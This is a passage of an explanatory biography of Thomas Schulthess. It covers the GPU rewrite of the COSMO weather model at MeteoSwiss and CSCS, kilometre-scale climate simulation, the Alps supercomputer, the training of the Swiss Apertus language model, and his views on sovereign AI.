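From 2010, MeteoSwiss, CSCS and ETH Zurich's climate modelling centre C2SM rewrote the dynamics in C++. They used a library called STELLA, which separates the formula for one grid point from the loops that apply it to every point. Fortran programmers usually write the two together. With STELLA, a scientist writes the formula once, and the library produces one version for ordinary processors and another for GPUs, each with its own loop order and memory layout. It can also merge successive stencils so that intermediate results stay on the chip.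 The team kept the physics in Fortran and added OpenACC directives, which mark the loops that the compiler should translate for the GPU.

The new dynamics code ran 2.2 to 2.4 times faster than the old code on ordinary processors. On GPUs, it ran 6.4 to 6.8 times faster than the old code on ordinary processors. Better code therefore accounted for a large part of the gain.

Fuhrer and colleagues later measured how close the program came to the best possible use of memory:

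$$\mathrm{MUE} = \frac{Q}{D}\cdot\frac{B}{\hat B} = 0.88 \times 0.76 = 0.67$$

Here $Q$ is the smallest amount of data the algorithm has to move, and $D$ is the amount the program moves. $B$ is the transfer rate the program achieves, and $\hat B$ is the highest rate the chip can reach with this kind of access. A version without the data-saving techniques moved data at nearly the full rate but moved about twice as much. It scored 0.44 and took 0.25 seconds per time step instead of 0.16. A program with a high transfer rate can therefore still be inefficient.

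### Forty times more computing

In 2012 MeteoSwiss's finest forecast had a grid spacing of 2.2 kilometres. According to CSCS and MeteoSwiss (2015), that was too coarse to model forming storm clouds precisely, and local events such as the foehn, a warm Alpine wind, were hard to predict. Many Alpine valleys are only a few kilometres across, so the model represented their floors with one or two points. Tests covering 18 days in July 2006 compared the wind observed in two valleys, at Altdorf and Lodrino, with simulations at 2.2 and 1.1 kilometres. Schulthess concluded that the simulations needed the finer grid to match the observations quantitatively.

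Christoph Schär, an atmospheric scientist at ETH Zurich, led the group that studied how fine a grid models need to simulate clouds. Its simulations suggested that results for Alpine storm clouds converge at a grid spacing of 1 to 2 kilometres, meaning that a finer grid changes little. Later work showed that the total amount of rising air converges but the sizes of individual clouds do not, so a 1 km model can correctly simulate how much heat and moisture storms carry upwards even if it gets the appearance of each storm wrong.

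The new forecast had 1158 × 774 × 80 boxes instead of 520 × 350 × 60, and time steps of 10 seconds instead of 20, because a smaller box allows only a shorter step. Together these changes multiply the work by 13. MeteoSwiss also wanted an ensemble, 21 five-day forecasts at 2.2 kilometres with slightly different starting conditions, whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is. With a better method for feeding in observations, the total came to 40 times the old workload. In *From “Piz Daint” to “Piz Kesch”*, Fuhrer and Schulthess (2015) broke down how they met it:

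$$2.8 \times 2.8 \times 2.3 \times 1.7 \times 1.3 \approx 40$$

The factors stand for three years of progress in processors, fuller use of the system, the move to GPUs, better code and more processors.

Cray built the machine, Piz Kesch, with GPUs from NVIDIA, whose engineers also helped to adapt the code. It filled two cabinets, each with 96 GPU cards and 24 ordinary processors. One cabinet produced the forecasts and the other stood ready as a backup. In September 2015, Fuhrer, Lapillonne and colleagues, in *Co-Designing a System for Regional Weather Prediction*, compared it with Piz Dora, a Cray with ordinary processors of the same period:

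| | Old code, ordinary processors | New code, ordinary processors | New code, GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for one ensemble forecast | 10.0 kWh | 6.2 kWh | 2.1 kWh |
| Time on eight processors | 6.4 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Cabinets for all 21 forecasts within two hours | 1.4 | 0.87 | 0.39 |

With the same code, the GPUs were 2.3 times faster and used a third of the energy. The old code calculated in double precision and the new code in single, so part of the gain in the first column comes from the lower precision rather than the rewrite. The team was also unsure how fair it was to compare two such different systems.

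These measurements undermine one of Schulthess's arguments. He had estimated that a conventional replacement would need 30 cabinets, assuming processors twice as fast but no gains from better code or fuller use of the machine. But the ensemble, about half of the new workload, would have fitted into one and a half conventional cabinets even with the old code, so his estimate was probably several times too high. The GPUs saved energy and space, but the forecast would have been possible without them.

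The 1.1 km forecast went into production on 1 April 2016, and the ensemble followed later that year. No other national weather service had yet used GPUs for its daily forecasts. By September the 1.1 km forecast ran every three hours, and its results for the next 33 hours were ready about 1 hour and 40 minutes after the simulation's starting time (Steiner 2016). CSCS and MeteoSwiss won a Swiss ICT Award for the system that year. In 2020 they replaced it with two newer GPU systems, Arolla and Tsa, according to CSCS (2020). MeteoSwiss switched from the COSMO model to ICON in 2024 and now runs it on Alps.

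### Almost the whole globe at one kilometre

Global climate models usually have grid spacings of 50 to 200 kilometres, so they cannot represent a thunderstorm directly and must estimate the average effect of clouds in each grid cell. Clouds are the leading source of uncertainty in climate projections. Fuhrer, Schulthess and nine colleagues therefore extended COSMO from a regional model to one covering the band between 80 degrees south and 80 degrees north, or 98.4 percent of the Earth's surface.

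They ran it on 4,888 of Piz Daint's GPUs with a spacing of 930 metres, about 35 billion grid points and a time step of 6 seconds. Ten simulated days took 15.3 hours, a rate of 0.043 simulated years per day, compared with 0.23 at a spacing of 1.9 kilometres. Simulating a full year at 930 metres would have used 596 megawatt-hours.

The simulation followed a standard test in which a small disturbance in a jet stream grows into a series of storms. Earlier studies had found that the result stopped changing once the grid spacing reached 25 kilometres. But at 930 metres, small whirls appeared along the weather fronts, 200 to 300 kilometres apart, some with heavier rain. This shows that a model can appear to converge and still lack a process that needs a much finer grid. The test was idealised, so it could show how fast the program ran but not whether its climate would be realistic. A 30-year simulation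 with all the physics would have taken 900 days.

### What a faster machine is for

Schulthess used weather and climate modelling to make a broader argument about supercomputing. In *Programming revisited* (2015), a commentary in *Nature Physics*, he observed that the fastest supercomputers had become about 1,000 times faster per decade, while climate programs had become only 100 times faster. He asked what this implied about other software, if even experts with carefully engineered programs used computers so poorly.

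His remedy was a separation of concerns, and STELLA was a working example of it. Scientists should describe the model and the mathematics in a form that does not depend on the hardware, and computer engineers should build the tools that translate this description for each machine.

Schulthess himself corrected the comparison of growth rates in *A useful definition of exascale computing for weather and climate modelling* (2020). The record-setting machines had also grown much larger and used far more electricity than those at weather centres. The share of peak speed that weather programs reached fell from about 50 percent to 5 percent over 25 years, a tenfold loss in total, not per decade.

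By then governments were funding exascale computers, machines capable of 10^18 operations per second. In *Reflecting on the Goal and Baseline for Exascale Computing* (2019), Schulthess, Peter Bauer, Schär, Torsten Hoefler, Fuhrer and Nils Wedi instead proposed the scientific goal of running a global model with a 1 km grid fast enough to simulate one year per day. They found that COSMO and the model of the European weather centre ECMWF were 100 to 250 times too slow for operational use at that resolution, even on all of Piz Daint. The two goals can lead to different designs. Doubling a chip's arithmetic units without changing its memory would double its peak speed but barely speed up COSMO's dynamics.

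For COSMO, Schulthess split a roughly 100-fold shortfall into steps. The model's grid lines converge towards the poles, which wastes points and forces short time steps, so a more even grid would gain a factor of 4. Better use of faster memory would gain a factor of 2. Spreading the work over more GPUs would gain a factor of 3, but this step is limited because a GPU with too few grid points sits partly idle. The last factor of 4 would have to come from new algorithms and processors.

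He set 2022 as the target date. The goal had still not been met in 2025, when *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) reported 145.7 simulated days (0.4 years) per day at 1.25 kilometres. That work used 8,192 GPUs on Alps and 20,480 on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. Even so, it was about nine times faster than the 2018 run, and it included the ocean, the land and the carbon cycle.

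A scientific goal is most useful for choosing a machine when that machine has one main purpose. MeteoSwiss had a single critical program, exclusive use of the hardware and a fixed deadline. Piz Daint served more than a hundred projects, and a design tuned to memory-intensive weather models might have suited some of the other projects badly.

### The price of rewriting

The adaptation of COSMO took about five years. Many of its users were meteorologists who knew Fortran, and few of them could change the new core, which was written in specialised C++. *Near-global climate simulation at 1 km resolution* noted that developers were still merging the GPU additions into the official version in 2018, two years after the forecasts began. *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024), from a Chinese-led climate modelling project, raised a similar objection to Kokkos, another C++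 tool for portable programs. It acknowledged that Kokkos runs well on many kinds of chip but pointed to "extra learning overhead" for Fortran programmers.

The alternative was to keep the Fortran and add directives everywhere, which would have avoided a rewrite at the start but created more work each time the hardware changed. In *Operational numerical weather prediction on a GPU-accelerated cluster supercomputer*, Osuna, Fuhrer and colleagues (2016) reported that STELLA ran simple parts of the dynamics 1.5 to 2 times faster than the best version with directives. When they tuned the Fortran code for radiation to GPUs, it became 1.9 times slower on ordinary processors, so they had to maintain separate versions of the critical passages.

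Schulthess added an economic argument in 2016. The whole software industry supports C++, while Fortran and directives depend on a much smaller market, and he asked who would pay to keep their compilers up to date. This only partly answers the worry about special tools, because STELLA, though it uses a common language, is itself a special tool with a small group of developers.

The rewritten core served MeteoSwiss for about eight years, across two generations of its GPU systems, which is a reasonable result for five years of work. Separating the science from the machine-specific code also worked in the 2025 global simulation, where it halved the program's complexity and made it faster.

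Schulthess's main contribution was to start HP2C, commit CSCS to GPUs and bring the partners together. Oliver Fuhrer of MeteoSwiss guided the day-to-day work on COSMO, and Schulthess called him "the perfect product owner". Tobias Gysi, Carlos Osuna and Xavier Lapillonne were among the main programmers. Hoefler, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, brought expertise in parallel computing and probably shaped the memory analysis. Bauer, at ECMWF, supplied the long record of how slowly weather programs had become faster.

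## Alps, Apertus and his position on sovereign AI

Alps, which took over the Swiss weather forecast in 2024, is the main supercomputer at CSCS. In an interview for Computer Weekly's *The story behind Alps, Europe’s second largest computer*, Schulthess traced its design to a 2015 peer review. The reviewers praised Piz Daint but told CSCS to prepare for large data sets and complicated workflows. CSCS chose Cray as the supplier around 2019, the year Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray.

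The first cabinets of Alps arrived in October 2020, and most of its computing power was added between January and June 2024. According to CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs*, Alps has 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 chips, four to a node. Each chip combines a 72-core CPU with a GPU that has 96 gigabytes of fast memory. Another 1,024 nodes contain only AMD CPUs, and about 300 more have other GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD, which lets programmers develop software for several kinds of chip.

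Alps sustains 434.9 petaflop/s on the TOP500 benchmark, which solves a huge system of equations in double precision. That is well over ten times Piz Daint's peak. AI training can use 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three decimal digits, and CSCS puts Alps's speed with these at 10,000 petaflop/s.

Alps entered the Top500 list of supercomputers in sixth place in June 2024, when it was only partly installed and reached 270 petaflop/s, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Swiss National Supercomputing Centre unveils Alps supercomputer*. Once complete, it ranked seventh. By November 2026 it had fallen to tenth with its speed unchanged, as Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026) reported, and the Chinese machine in first place was five times faster. The list's compilers said that much new hardware now goes into AI data centres instead of supercomputers, so the ranking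 probably overstates how Alps compares with other machines for AI.

Running and cooling Alps takes up to about 10 megawatts. ITPro's *Swiss supercomputer Alps comes online, aimed at complex AI development* put the expected electricity bill at CHF 15 to 21 million a year. The Lugano site can currently draw 11 megawatts and could expand to 25, according to CSCS (2026).

### One machine, many clusters

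On earlier supercomputers, every user had to work with the same software. Schulthess compared this to having only a hammer and making every problem look like a nail. CSCS divides Alps into "versatile software-defined clusters", or vClusters. Each looks like a dedicated supercomputer to its users, although all the nodes remain on one network.

In Bianco, Hoefler and colleagues (2025), *Using Acceleration as a Service (XaaS)*, a talk that Schulthess co-wrote, the work of building a vCluster has three layers:

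1. Infrastructure engineers give a group of nodes a common label and reboot them with a basic operating system and drivers. They also separate the group's network traffic from everyone else's.
2. Platform engineers write a list of about ten services for the group, such as login, storage, health checks and a scheduler that decides which job runs when.
3. Users add their own software, often in a container, a package that holds a program together with the libraries it needs.

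The talk calls this a "separation of concerns", the principle that Schulthess had promoted for weather programs. Staff still move nodes between vClusters by hand, changing the labels and reconfiguring the nodes. This lets them give one project more chips for a few weeks.

MeteoSwiss runs its ICON model in one vCluster. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a national laboratory with large X-ray and neutron facilities, runs its own user programme in another. A vCluster called Clariden serves AI research. An extension of Alps in Lausanne serves as the backup for MeteoSwiss, so the forecast can continue if there is a failure in Lugano.

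MeteoSwiss has also begun to forecast with machine learning. Schulthess reported in April 2026 that its new model was 24 hours ahead of pure simulation in skill, meaning its three-day forecast is roughly as good as a simulated two-day one. Simulation still matters, because MeteoSwiss used ICON to compute detailed records of past Swiss weather for this work.

vClusters are only partly separated, because they share storage and an internet connection. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes two incidents during the preparation of AI training data. In one, a processing job put so much load on the shared storage that other users temporarily lost access to some of its capacity. In the other, researchers checked so many websites at once that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. A block on CSCS's addresses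 would have cut off services that unrelated projects needed.

The management software caused longer-lasting trouble. In his April 2026 talk, *Sovereign AI and Data*, Schulthess called Cray's first version "monolithic and inflexible" and said CSCS had been correcting its design flaws since 2020. He also blamed inertia at CSCS, which reorganised in 2021 and then spent two years changing how its staff worked. He said HPE still struggles to support the product. CSCS plans to replace it in 2027 with OpenCHAMI, an open-source system it is developing with American national laboratories, the University of Bristol, HPE and Dell.

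### Training Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne, started the Swiss AI Initiative in 2023 to develop transparent AI for research and society. Its best-known product is Apertus, a large language model available with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. A large language model adjusts its parameters as it trains on vast amounts of text, learning to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

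Apertus is Latin for "open". Many companies publish only a model's "weights", the finished parameters that people can download and run. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) released Apertus's weights along with its training code, intermediate versions and the scripts that reconstruct its training data.

The training data came to 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it in languages other than English. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. The team applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to data collected earlier too, which removed about 10 percent of the English data and 5 percent of the rest. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text.

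To stop the model from reciting its sources, the team used a variant of the Goldfish objective. Ordinary training scores the model on every token, whereas this method leaves some out:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token $x_i$, $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that are not skipped. The choice of skipped tokens depends on the words just before them, so the same tokens are skipped each time a passage is repeated. The model never learns to predict those tokens and tends to depart from the original wording when it reaches one. In the team's tests, this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

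The large model occupies about 150 gigabytes, too much for one GPU, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate values. The team therefore split each layer across the four GPUs of a node and spread the layers over several nodes. Many copies of the model, each divided this way, processed different texts at the same time and combined their corrections to the parameters.

On 4,096 GPUs, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter and token, so the sustained rate was

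$$6 \times (70\times10^{9}) \times 723 \approx 3.0\times10^{14}$$

operations per second per GPU, about a third of the 16-bit peak. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU hours. Coles and colleagues reported a total of over 6 million in about three months, so crashes and slow periods probably added little to the final bill.

Keeping losses that low took a lot of work, because faults that are rare on one node become routine on hundreds. In a later training stage, two programs on the same node sometimes picked the same network port and crashed. The chance was about 0.6 percent on a small system, but on 256 nodes it was roughly

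$$1-(1-0.006)^{256} \approx 0.79$$

The team also saved a copy of the model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes on 4,096 GPUs, to limit the work lost in a crash. Early runs were erratic until the engineers moved the training data from shared hard disks to faster solid-state storage and worked around a fault in NVIDIA's driver. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling.

Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich led the Apertus project. Their research groups chose the data, the model's design and the training method. CSCS provided the Alps supercomputer and made the software run reliably at this scale. Its engineers also made one of the model's mathematical functions about 20 percent faster by rewriting it for the GPU. All 17 members of the core team came from the two universities, while 13 CSCS employees were contributors. Schulthess was one of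 twelve advisers. His part in Apertus was therefore mainly to provide the infrastructure.

### Releases and uses

The first version of Apertus came out on 2 September 2025. In a talk in May, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Salathé (2026) announced version 1.5 for June and version 2 for the following winter. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that version 1.5 came out in July. The official roadmap now lists version 2 for 2027.

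Version 1.5 of Apertus accepts images and audio as well as text, and can reason through a problem before answering. According to *Apertus v1.5 8B*, it can consider up to 262,144 tokens of text at once, four times the earlier limit. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reported that the team agreed in September 2026 with Proton, a Swiss software company, to receive voluntary feedback from users of its AI assistant.

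People had downloaded Apertus four million times by its first anniversary, though downloads are a poor measure of use. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments. The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate administrative documents, some of them confidential, and a Singaporean project adapted it for Southeast Asian languages. But Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for answering citizens' questions, had not used it for clients because the model's answers did not follow the provided sources closely enough. An engineer at Artificialy, which uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared.

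### What Schulthess means by sovereign AI

In his April 2026 talk, Schulthess divided sovereign AI into four dimensions. Infrastructure means control of data centres, hardware and software. Data sovereignty means storing, processing and training on data under applicable law. Model sovereignty means developing and training "local" models, and operational control means keeping authority to run and govern the systems. His closing advice was to "invest in things we can sustain", meaning open-source software and models, and collaboration on data and infrastructure.

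Two months later he gave an interview for Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026). In the introduction, the journalist René Jaun summarised his view that it is possible to be digitally sovereign, but not autonomous. *Digitale Souveränität* (2026), from Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), similarly equates sovereignty with cooperation and freedom of choice rather than self-sufficiency.

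By Schulthess's definition of sovereign AI, Switzerland does best on models and operation. Nobody can withdraw the published weights of Apertus, and any organisation with suitable hardware can run them. CSCS operates Alps in Switzerland with its own staff.

Hardware is the obvious gap in sovereignty, since NVIDIA, AMD and HPE are all American. Coles and colleagues called the help of HPE and NVIDIA "instrumental" to the training. CSCS could work around some faults itself, but it had to wait for NVIDIA to repair others in its drivers. The team also relied on a foreign model to prepare training data, using a classifier based on Qwen, a Chinese model, to filter the examples that teach Apertus how to answer.

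The distinction between sovereignty and autonomy answers part of this objection. An export ban would not switch off the chips already in Lugano, and OpenCHAMI should make CSCS less dependent on HPE. But a ban could prevent Switzerland from buying its next machine, which it will need fairly soon. In September 2025 Schulthess and his co-authors warned that Alps would soon be too small for pre-training, the long first stage of learning from raw text, which they said uses 99 percent of the resources. They expected the power needs of machines for pre-training to grow from tens to hundreds of megawatts. The Lugano site could not supply that much even after its planned expansion.

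Sharing a machine with other countries would help with the size. An example from the same talk is LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that a consortium deployed. But sharing a machine would also mean sharing decisions about who uses it and when, which weakens operational control. Schulthess's four dimensions can therefore conflict, and a small country may have to give up some of one to get more of another.

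Schulthess told Netzwoche that new machines usually fill up gradually, but that Alps was fully used almost from the start, largely because of AI and the pre-training of Apertus. The final run of the large model took about 6 percent of a year's GH200 time and, at the expected prices, electricity worth roughly CHF 1 million. That seems modest for a national language model, but the run occupied up to 38 percent of the GH200 chips while it lasted, and the figures leave out earlier experiments, the smaller model and later training. The project's community lead acknowledged debate about its share of public computing.

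### Is a weaker model worth having?

Marcel Salathé, a professor at EPFL, called Apertus the best fully open academic model in the world, but said it could not match commercial models because of resource and legal constraints. The word "academic" excludes models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which are also fully open. Commercial developers can spend far more on computing and can train on licensed or undisclosed data that the Apertus team rules out.

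Schlag replied in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its purpose is to give organisations a transparent basis for their own systems. Schulthess had made a related argument in EPFL's *Apertus* at the first release, saying that it was "not a conventional case of technology transfer from research to product" but a way to drive innovation and strengthen expertise in AI.

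A member of the team told the IT company ti&m that Apertus suits sensitive work because organisations can host it themselves and keep control of their data. Stronger models with downloadable weights, including Chinese ones, offer the same advantage. Apertus also lets users know what went into the model, and the project gives Switzerland a group of people who know how to train another. Schulthess's argument about expertise is therefore the better defence of the project, but it depends on the team continuing to train new versions, which requires access to a larger machine.

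Businesses will also have to run Apertus somewhere other than Alps. Schulthess told Computer Weekly that CSCS cannot allow commercial activities on the machine because it is publicly funded and "subsidies don't scale". CSCS launched a service for running version 1.5, but only for its own users and, through them, Swiss academia.

Schulthess seems to have said very little in public about AI safety. The closest he has come is a September 2025 slide on how a model develops from one version to the next. It includes "red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) to measure and reduce bias, misinformation and risks to privacy and society, and alignment with "Swiss values" to encourage society and business to adopt the model. He takes no position in it on how governments should regulate AI. The Apertus technical report, on which he was an adviser, warns that the model can invent facts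 and produce toxic text, and that organisations should test it further before deploying it.

### His roles as of December 2026

Schulthess was still director of CSCS in the June 2026 interview, and there is no public sign of a successor. Online profiles that month also listed him as a professor at ETH Zurich. His documented role in the Swiss AI Initiative is adviser on Apertus.

NCCR MARVEL's *Thomas Schulthess* lists him as a member of the executive committee of MARVEL, a Swiss research network for computational materials science, and as co-leader of its high-performance computing project since May 2018. The page is undated but was online in June 2026. The Swiss government funds such networks for at most twelve years and MARVEL began in 2014, so his role there may have ended.

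He also sits on the supervisory board of ParTec, a supercomputing company in Munich. ParTec's *Annual General Meeting approves all agenda items with a large majority* (2024) lists him as one of the board's three members, and his undated profile at ParTec was online in June 2026. He held an appointment as distinguished visiting scientist at Oak Ridge, according to the Simons Foundation's *Thomas Schulthess, Ph.D*, a profile online in April 2024. It is unclear whether he still holds it.
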